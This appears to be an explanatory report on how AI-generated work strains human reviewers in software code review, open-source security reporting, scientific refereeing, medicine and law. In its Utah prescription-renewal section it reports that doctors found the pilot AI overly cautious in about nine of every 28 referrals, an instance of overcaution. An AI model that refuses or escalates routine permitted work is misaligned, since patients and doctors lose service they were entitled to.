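The last row shows an improvement, probably because AI writes descriptions that people used to leave out. Survey respondents were also less likely than before to see authors ignore their comments, though several interviewees complained about this. The interviewees reviewed more code than most, and many worked on old programs that AI handled badly, so they may have seen the worst problems.

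One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another could no longer spend less time on code from people known to be careful, because it was unclear how much of the code they had written or read. Reviewers who don't know this have to check a senior engineer's work as closely as an intern's, so reviewing takes longer even if the number of changes stays the same.

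Respondents said, by 56% to 22%, that keeping up with reviews had become harder. Some 82% had used AI to help them review, and most of those thought it made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet respondents who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't.

Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy review loads lead reviewers to use AI, rather than the other way around. One interviewee built a review tool after realising that reviewing could fill an eight-hour day. An increase in the number of reviews can also outweigh the time AI saves on each one. If AI cuts the average review from 30 minutes to 20 but the number of reviews rises from ten a week to twenty, the weekly total rises from five hours to nearly seven.

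People also need to check AI review comments. Of the respondents who had seen such comments, 89% had checked whether they were valid, and more than half said that the AI missed important problems or wrote too much at least half the time. These results don't show that AI review is useless, since the same reviewers might have struggled more without it. A trial that gave AI tools to randomly chosen reviewers would provide better evidence than the survey of whether the tools help.

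Most of the answers come from memory, and only 9% of those invited replied. People who were unhappy about AI may have been more likely to respond, but so may people who were enthusiastic about it.

### Fast merges in public projects

Projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, merge AI agents' changes faster than people's, which seems odd if review is holding AI back. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the pull requests of 2,860 public repositories. In May 2025, the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents' pull requests and about five hours for people's. By early 2026, the medians were two to three hours for agents and eight hours for people.

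Some of these changes can hardly have had any review after the pull request was opened. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests within a minute. These had a median of 68 changed lines, compared with 104 for the other agent-written pull requests, and less often touched important configuration files. The developer who gave the agent the task may also have read the result before opening the pull request, and the merge time would not include that review.

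Merge times differ widely between tools. Projects merged 42.9% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex within a minute, but only 0.1% of those from GitHub Copilot. Codex also produced nearly two thirds of the sample, so an average for "AI agents" mostly describes how people used Codex. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports a median decision time of under an hour for pull requests from Codex, nine hours for those from the agent Devin and 13 hours for those from Copilot. Merge times also leave out pull requests that projects rejected or never decided on, which made up 28.5% of the agent-written pull requests in that study.

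Agents may look successful only because they work where review is lenient. For example, a relaxed project might merge 95% of human changes and 92% of agents' changes, while a strict one merges 60% and 55%. If people send half their changes to each project, the two projects together merge 77.5% of human changes. If agents send 90% of theirs to the relaxed project, the two merge 88.3% of agents' changes, even though each project merges human changes at a higher rate.

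*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found this pattern in files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of the pull requests that agents wrote without disclosure, compared with 78.9% of those that humans wrote. Within the same repository, however, undisclosed agent pull requests were four percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones, and disclosed ones were about ten points less likely.

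Small size helps explain why projects merge some agent-written changes faster than others, but agents don't always make smaller changes than people do. In the same study, agents' pull requests had medians of 247 lines with disclosure and 302 without, compared with 71 for human ones.

Human approval can still be an obstacle. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at pull requests meant to make programs run faster in five repositories. The projects merged 41% of the AI agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Most of both kinds received a review or comment from someone other than the author. But reviewers approved only 35% of the agents' changes, compared with 53% of the human ones, and projects merged about 95% of approved changes of either kind. People could also often merge their own work without approval, which agents rarely could. In the crewAI project, the same code deletion was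 merged under a human's name but stalled under a bot's. So whether a change was merged seems to have depended on who submitted it as well as what it did, because of either the reviewers' judgment or the rules they followed.

Public projects have also started to check agents' work more. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for human-written ones. Many public projects had begun by merging agents' changes without review, whereas the company with the order to double output started with nearly complete human review and cut it back when volume rose.

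Whether the new checks are independent depends on how we count the person who gave the agent its task. In the average project, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, and somebody else took part in another 25.4%. If we count the agent as the author, 65.5% had an independent human reviewer, more than the 48% for human-written changes. If we count the agent as a tool, the person who set the task was checking their own work, and only 25.4% had an independent reviewer. The lower figure seems more relevant to spreading knowledge through a team. The person who set the task may be a good reviewer for catching the agent's mistakes, if they read the code.

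Review counts can also overstate human review because bots write some of the reviews. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agents' changes received a review, but most of those were reviewed only by other agents. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of all agent-written changes, almost the same share as for human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an agent, so even a count of human comments can exaggerate how much people discussed the code.

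### What stable revert rates can show

To see whether less human checking let more bad code through, He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all the company's pull requests. Developers who had just merged an AI-written change were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but they were also more likely, by almost the same amount, to open a new feature there. They seem to have been busier in general rather than doing extra repairs.

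This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because teams would probably have had to revert more changes if the lighter checks had let through many that visibly broke the product. But it doesn't show what human review had been contributing. Bots may have caught the faults that people used to catch, AI may have written better code by 2026, or human reviewers may never have caught many faults that lead to a revert.

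A steady revert rate is less reassuring when the volume of changes has tripled, because customers notice the number of failures rather than the percentage. A company that reverts 1% of its changes has ten failures to deal with if it makes 1,000 changes, and 31 if it makes 3,100. The revert rate also excludes faults that nobody finds for months, such as security holes, and code that works but makes the next change harder.

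Developers can repair a faulty change with another change instead of undoing it. AI makes repairs easier, so a company might revert less often even if its code has become worse. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The additional fixes may have been repairs to new AI-written code, or developers may have had more time for old bugs. He et al. had no bug-tracker records to settle this. Their test of follow-up fixes would also miss repairs made by another developer or months later.

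Evidence from public projects is similarly reassuring, within limits. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely. But people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and the comparison covers only changes that had passed whatever review the projects required, so it doesn't show how the rejected changes would have performed or what would happen if projects stopped reviewing changes.

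Results from Faros' customers were much worse. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, found 54% more bugs per developer, more than three times as many incidents per pull request, and 31% more pull requests merged without any review. Incidents are failures in software already in use, so they could become more common even if reverts did not. The same warning about vendor evidence applies, and much else changed at these firms as they adopted AI. Still, a company that lets bots replace reviewers would learn more from its incidents, and from rechecking a random sample of approved changes, than from its revert rate.

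## What happens when AI output reaches volunteer maintainers and referees?

A company with too many pull requests can hire reviewers or tell its programmers to slow down, because it pays for both the writing and the checking. Open-source projects, which publish code for anyone to use, and scientific journals have much less control, because strangers send them work and mostly unpaid people check it. Nobody can order a volunteer to review more, and the review takes almost none of the sender's time.

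Suppose a project pays $500 for each real security flaw reported. With AI, a stranger can produce a report for $1, and one report in a hundred identifies a real flaw. Each report earns the sender $5 on average, so sending more is profitable. If a maintainer (someone who looks after the project's code) needs two hours to check each report, the project spends 200 hours of maintainers' time for every real flaw it confirms.

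Daniel Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quotes a similar calculation from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in engineers' time, not including any fixes.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

Stenberg founded and still leads curl, software that transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations. From 2019, the project offered bug bounties, which are payments for reporting genuine security flaws. In 2025 it received a stream of reports that looked professional but described functions that didn't exist or crashes that had never happened. Fewer than one report in twenty that year identified a real vulnerability. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025 reports that in one December week the project received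 twelve submissions through HackerOne, a website for reporting flaws, and confirmed none of them.

Stenberg tried several less drastic remedies before the project closed the bounty at the start of February 2026. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree.

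Reports to curl became less frequent at first, as Stenberg noted in *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026. They increased again in March, but most were now accurate. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and curl was confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI use.

Closing the bounty may have removed some of the worst reports, but it can't explain the increase in good ones. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better AI models are the more likely cause. Some projects still receive a lot of poor work. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects suffered most and their maintainers ranked burnout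 as their top concern.

### More work from better reports

Accurate reports made curl's maintainers busier. At the 2025 rate, 100 reports to the project would contain fewer than five vulnerabilities. Twice as many reports at the 2026 rates would contain about 31 vulnerabilities and 86 ordinary bugs.

A maintainer can close a false report after showing that it is false, but a real one takes more work. According to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), someone has to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch (a repair to the code), find out when the flaw first appeared, and write a public advisory, while discussing all this with the reporter and the rest of the team. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

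Assessing a report usually takes longer than writing the patch. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer. They can run to hundreds of lines, and AI systems are poor at distinguishing vulnerabilities, which an attacker could exploit, from ordinary bugs. In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. Curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the disagreement.

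Security reports also delayed other changes to curl. In *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026, Stenberg mentioned an apology to contributors for not merging more of their pull requests, because security work had taken up the time. The project then refused vulnerability reports for all of July, and the maintainers went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. July was also partly a holiday, and the queue of pull requests grew, so the month doesn't show how much faster curl could develop with fewer reports.

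Maintainers can handle the most serious flaws ahead of other reports. On 15 September Anthropic reported one to curl's team, which confirmed it within hours. The maintainers shortened the release cycle by two weeks and published a fixed version on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

When AI finds a flaw in someone else's software, security specialists usually first reproduce it and decide whether it is real, a step known as triage. If it is, they report it privately to the maintainers, who repair the code and release a new version. Users are protected from the flaw only after they install that version.

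In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding such flaws. The company also used the model to scan open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the findings of all its Claude models:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
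| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

The share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched has risen since 22 May, when it was 6% (97 of 1,596), according to figures quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. But over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the average patching rate over that period, about three a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

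The real backlog is probably smaller. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and may decide a finding is harmless, as curl's maintainers often did. Many of the reports were also recent, and software maintainers conventionally have about 90 days before the details become public.

Anthropic calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step" in reporting flaws, and outside firms had checked only 17% of the candidate flaws. But faster triage alone would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May update, reports that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

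Companies repaired their own code much faster. In the same update, Anthropic says that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This suggests that maintainers' time limited open-source repairs more than AI's ability did. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic sells the product and doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many companies took part. Firefox is also open-source, but Mozilla's paid engineers fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview in a single release. Having paid staff may matter more than whether the code is open.

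### Papers and referees

Scientific referees are usually unpaid as well, and their workload was growing before AI could write a convincing paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 9,500 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. It had about 20,500 reviewers in 2025, so if each paper got four reviews, each reviewer would handle about four papers. Submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, rose from about 11,600 for 2025 to more than 19,000 for 2026.

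Much of this growth comes from the popularity of AI research rather than from AI-written papers. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of AI in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They used changes in writing style to estimate when researchers had started using AI, and found that those researchers then posted between a third and 60% more papers, depending on the website. Among papers written with AI, those with more complex language were less likely to be published, the reverse of the usual pattern, so referees and editors could no longer rely on polished writing as a quick way to tell good papers from weak ones.

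The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteer moderators who check whether a paper is suitable but don't referee it. In October 2025 its computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. The section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review at a journal or conference. In January 2026 arXiv stopped letting first-time submitters qualify with just a university email address. They needed to be an author of an earlier paper on the site or have the endorsement of an established author.

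The rule on review articles reduces the work of arXiv's moderators partly by sending authors to referees, who are also short of time. Slow refereeing delays the official publication of ordinary research papers more than their use, because other researchers can read and build on a paper as soon as arXiv posts it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check whether a proof is correct without using up referees' time. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but they could not verify all its computer calculations. From 2003 to 2014, Hales led a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step.

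Mathematicians can use a proof assistant such as Lean to check proofs. They write the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic or results it has already checked. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether it has a hundred lines or a million. Anyone can repeat it, so a referee no longer has to verify the argument by hand.

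People still need to read the theorem and its definitions, because the kernel can't check whether they express what the author meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, so a familiar formula can have an unexpected meaning. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The proof was correct, but mathematicians soon noticed that its wording of the problem was easier to prove than another version, which it didn't solve.

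A referee also has to check that the author added no convenient axioms, and Lean can automatically list the ones a proof uses. The referee must judge whether the result is new and interesting, and someone may want to understand why it is true. These tasks can take a long time, but a short theorem may need only a page of careful reading, even when its proof fills a book.

### Which responses reduced the load

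A fee can discourage careless senders. In the bounty example, suppose the project charges $20 per report and refunds it if the flaw is real. Someone who is right once in a hundred reports now loses nearly $16 per report on average. A researcher who spends $100 worth of time on each report and is right half the time still gains $140. But such a fee does little to reduce the number of accurate reports, which became curl's main problem in 2026. The AI conference IJCAI introduced a $100 fee for 2026, exempted papers whose authors had submitted nothing else, and promised to use the money to support reviewers.

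Limits on submissions are effective even when the submissions are good, though they can also turn away valuable work. The National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research, capped applications at six per lead researcher per year from September 2025, after one person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Curl's July pause was stricter. Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while, but it only postponed the reports.

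Conferences, unlike curl, can require authors to review one another's papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, did this in 2025 and rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers because an author had been a grossly negligent reviewer. The threat of rejection gives reviewers a reason to do the work, but it can't guarantee that they read carefully.

Asking senders to do more of the work seems most useful when their reports are accurate. In Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits, paid engineers check AI findings before maintainers see them, and help write patches and tests. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs across 70 projects, and maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them (23%). That is almost twice the share for Anthropic's findings, but projects applied to join the programme and the mix of bugs may differ. Of the 679 bugs with a submitted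 fix, maintainers had merged 69%. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft also did much of the sorting themselves, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

A maintainer still has to review a supplied patch, but Stenberg thinks even one that is 80% right saves time. He also thinks a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault, helps prove the problem is real and can become a test for the repair. In October 2026 curl began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help assess and fix them. This doesn't reduce the total work, and it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the repair.

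Money for maintainers would increase review capacity directly. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can help produce patches but can't pay a maintainer's wages. Stenberg has asked companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can employ more developers. During the July pause, only paying customers could count on help with security problems, and no new company signed up.

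## What slows AI in medicine and law?

Unlike most open-source maintainers, doctors and lawyers charge for their time, so when demand for review grows, the extra fees can pay for more reviewers. But training a doctor or lawyer takes years, and the law often requires one of them to sign off on the work. The software company could choose to let software approve its easy pull requests, but a hospital can't decide on its own to do the same with easy cases.

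### From a good test to routine use

The need for FDA clearance has not kept AI tools for radiology, the specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, off the US market. By mid-2025 the agency had listed about 1,250 AI devices, roughly three quarters of them for radiology. The maker of a program that finds lung tumours, for example, usually needs clearance before selling it. Most AI devices take a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. This typically takes months and rarely requires a trial of whether patients do better.

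A hospital then needs to know whether the program works on its own patients. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a program to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but only 0.82 at a third. It had partly learned to recognise where an X-ray came from, which helped because pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other.

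Someone also has to pay for medical AI. American insurers usually pay the same fee for reading a scan whether or not software helped, so the hospital gains only if the program saves staff time, improves care or attracts patients. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched 11 billion American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 for AI procedures with their own billing codes. The most common was an analysis of blood flow in the heart's arteries, with 67,306 claims, followed by a test for diabetic eye disease, with 15,097. These counts leave out AI that hospitals use without billing for it separately.

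Liability usually falls on the doctor who signs the report and on the hospital. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI warning may have to explain that decision in court, so radiologists have reason to check every warning carefully. In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI test for diabetic eye disease that avoids much of this problem. It gives a result without a doctor's interpretation, and its maker accepted liability for the program's errors. Yet few clinics billed for it in the next five years. Even without a doctor's sign-off, they still had to buy a camera, train someone to use it and arrange treatment for patients with the disease.

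Software also has to suit the way people already work. A warning that opens in a separate window or arrives after the radiologist has finished the report creates extra work.

### Why radiologists still have jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

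In a 2024 European Society of Radiology survey, 48% of respondents used AI, up from 20% in 2018. But a radiologist counts as a user after adopting one program that flags bleeding in the brain, even if it helps with only a few of the day's scans. Most products on sale looked for one problem on one type of scan, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong. This narrowness was a limit of the technology, and more general models could remove it.

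Interpreting images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that it took up about 36% of their time. They spent the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans, performing procedures and teaching. By Amdahl's law, software that read images instantly would make these radiologists at most about 1.6 times as productive (1/(1 − 0.36)). Hospitals could easily use that capacity, because the population is ageing and doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

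Requiring a doctor's signature also protects jobs, but employment figures can't show how much, because the narrow range of tasks the products handle and the growing number of scans would have protected jobs even without the rule. A better test would be to relax the rule and see whether jobs are lost.

### One reader instead of two

Swedish breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace most of the second readings. From 2021 to 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial program scored each mammogram in the AI arm from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

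The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which women or their doctors discover after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the full results with their colleagues:

| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
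| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 93 | 82 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers. The widely reported 12% fall in interval cancers is much less certain because there were so few cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* more cautiously calls the numbers comparable, although its headline says AI finds more. The trial showed that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, as the researchers had designed it to do.

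Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed there over the next two years. Most of the extra cancers probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed in that time. Finding them early may save lives later, but some would never have harmed the women, who were treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many belong to each group.

Relaxing the rule that two people must read every mammogram saved radiologists far more time than better software could have under the old rule. The new rule still requires at least one radiologist to read each mammogram, so readings can't fall by more than half, and the reduction in MASAI was already close to that. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same software would save no second readings.

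The trial's full results appeared nearly five years after the first women joined, partly because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI into its screening programme in late 2021 without waiting for these results. By 2024, researchers there had reported about a third less reading and a higher detection rate. This evidence came sooner but is weaker, because it compares screening with AI to earlier years rather than to a randomised control group.

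### When hospitals should have waited

Epic's sepsis predictor, which missed most cases in practice, was easy for hospitals to adopt because Epic built it into record software they already used and it did not go through FDA clearance. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on before outside researchers had published a large test of it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study of a program that alerts hospital staff to possible sepsis. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays studied. The program raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one real case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. The program missed the other 1,709 cases. It caught only 183 patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the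 group an alert could have helped most.

A hospital that spent six months testing Epic's program on its own patients would have looked slow, but the delay would have been justified. In 2022 Epic revised the program and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported on a sepsis alert system at five hospitals connected with Johns Hopkins University. Among the patients with sepsis whom it flagged, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one did so in that time. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so doctors may have responded faster to patients who were easier to treat. Still, the result suggests that an accurate alert helps little unless someone on the ward is free to act on it.

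### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since 2024 a Utah state office has been able to suspend specific state rules for companies that want to test AI. The profession's regulator must also sign each agreement, which lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The pilot covers 191 common drugs and excludes controlled substances.

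In the pilot, the AI first checks the patient's identity, prescription and medical history, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. In phase one, a doctor reviews every recommendation before it goes to the pharmacist. In phase two, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist. Originally, Doctronic could move to phase two after doctors had reviewed 250 renewals in total. The state later changed this to 250 for each group of drugs, according to the Utah AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If there were ten groups, doctors would have to review 2,500 renewals before every group could move to phase two.

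Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. Doctors agreed at once with about 66 of those and wanted more information about the other six or so. The AI referred the remaining 28 to doctors, who thought about nine of these referrals were overly cautious. So doctors found the AI too cautious more often than they questioned its approvals.

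By a more favorable measure, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate, meaning that either the first doctor or a second one thought so. Second doctors reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so they could raise the figure but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself show that an AI is safe to use alone. A refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and a doctor who reads only what the AI collected may miss this too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

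Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The AI did much of the work, but doctors had to review every renewal, so it can't have saved them as much time as Doctronic hopes it eventually will. The delay was deliberate and does not seem excessive. Even if 250 renewals cause no serious harm, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious harm is below about 1.2%. A rate close to that would be far too high for a drug that millions of people take.

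In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused because doctors were still reviewing every refill, but they set up a joint working group with the board. In slides for the board, titled *Healthcare AI*, the state asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals waiting in a programme meant to speed up the approval of AI.

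### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI write first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne scan their faces with an app from Nolla Health and answer health questions. The AI can then choose from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. It can't prescribe pills, and it has to refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

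Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | None stated | One reviews a sample, and every side effect or referral |

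*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a weekly sample in the pilot's last stage, but according to the state, the sample must be monthly and at least 10%. To move to a later stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious side effects and written permission from the state. If a serious side effect occurs, every case returns to advance review.

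If the company wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month, its physicians would have to do 2,000 reviews in the first stage, 1,000 in the second and about 100 in the third, even if its technology did not change. The small numbers of patients are enough for acne cream, because serious harm is rare and patients can usually stop using it, but they would not be enough for a blood thinner.

Even when no doctor reviews a prescription before it goes out, it is issued under the licence of a physician, who is answerable for it. The company's agreement with Utah's AI office bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health-law professor Michelle Mello says that courts have not worked out how to divide the blame, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

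Utah also can't suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, another law professor, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs FDA permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it wouldn't intervene in the renewal pilot. A company that relies on that signal could have to stop if the FDA reversed its position.

### Who may give legal advice

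Lawyers' tools undergo less testing than doctors' tools, but AI may still do little to make legal services cheaper. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) identify three bottlenecks: rules about who may practise law, opposing sides that both use AI, and the time judges and clients need to understand what the AI produced.

American states generally forbid people without a law licence from applying the law to someone else's situation, which can stop even simple help. More than 70% of people sued over a debt lose because they never respond. New York offers them a form with boxes to tick, but one box is for "laches", a defence based on the other side's delay. Upsolve, a nonprofit, began training volunteers to explain the form and asked a federal court to protect them from New York's rules. The court agreed, but an appeals court threw out the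 order because the judge had applied the wrong constitutional test. Better technology would not have solved this problem, because the volunteers already knew enough to help.

AI tools face the same uncertainty. LegalZoom, which automates legal forms, has been fighting lawsuits over unauthorised practice of law since at least 2011. It had to compensate customers and change parts of its business, but it stayed in the market. The rules have made such services riskier and more expensive without banning them altogether. They do little to stop someone from asking a general chatbot about a debt, but they matter more to a charity that wants to offer a specialised tool and can't afford a lawsuit.

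Most US states forbid non-lawyers from owning law firms. This makes it harder to build large firms that share billing, marketing and customer service. A 2017 survey by Clio, which sells software to lawyers, found that lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. AI could lower prices for ordinary clients by taking over some of the office work, even if it never gave legal advice.

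Utah and Arizona have tested looser rules for legal services. Arizona dropped its restrictions on law firm ownership, and the number of approved firms there grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah ran a sandbox but later tightened its entry requirements, and the number of approved firms there fell from 39 to 11 over the same period. These opposite trends suggest that the rules limit how many new kinds of firm can operate. They don't show whether clients paid less or whether the firms used much AI.

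Utah's office received only 20 complaints in total, which Curl and colleagues treat as a sign that consumers suffered little harm. But they point out that clients find it hard to judge legal work even after a case ends. A client who doesn't notice bad advice won't complain about it, so the low number is only mildly reassuring.

### When both sides have AI

What matters in a lawsuit is often whether your lawyers did better work than the other side's. Cheaper work may then lead both sides to do more of it. A standard economic model of contests, due to Gordon Tullock, makes this argument precise. Suppose one side does x hours' worth of legal work, the other does y, and the first side wins with probability x/(x + y). If the case is worth V and an hour's worth of work costs c, that side chooses x to maximise

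Vx/(x + y) − cx

When both sides of a case worth V pay the same hourly cost c, each buys V/(4c) hours of work and spends V/4. In a case worth $100,000, with work at $250 an hour, each side buys 100 hours for $25,000. If AI lowers the cost to $25 an hour, each side buys 1,000 hours, still spends $25,000 and still has a 50% chance of winning.

If only one side in a dispute has AI, that side wins 91% of the time, and each side spends about $8,300. This gives a client a strong reason to use AI and the opponent a strong reason to follow. AI use can therefore spread quickly through law firms while the price of settling a dispute stays the same.

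In the model, the outcome depends only on how much work each side does relative to the other. But more legal work won't help much if the facts are obvious or the court limits the number of pages. Many people also need legal help where there is no opponent, such as with a will, and AI can lower the price of that help in the usual way.

Some evidence comes from the history of discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search but also created far more of them. Lawyers could request too many documents, to make the other side pay for the search, or hand over too many, to bury the useful pages. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages for each page they used at trial.

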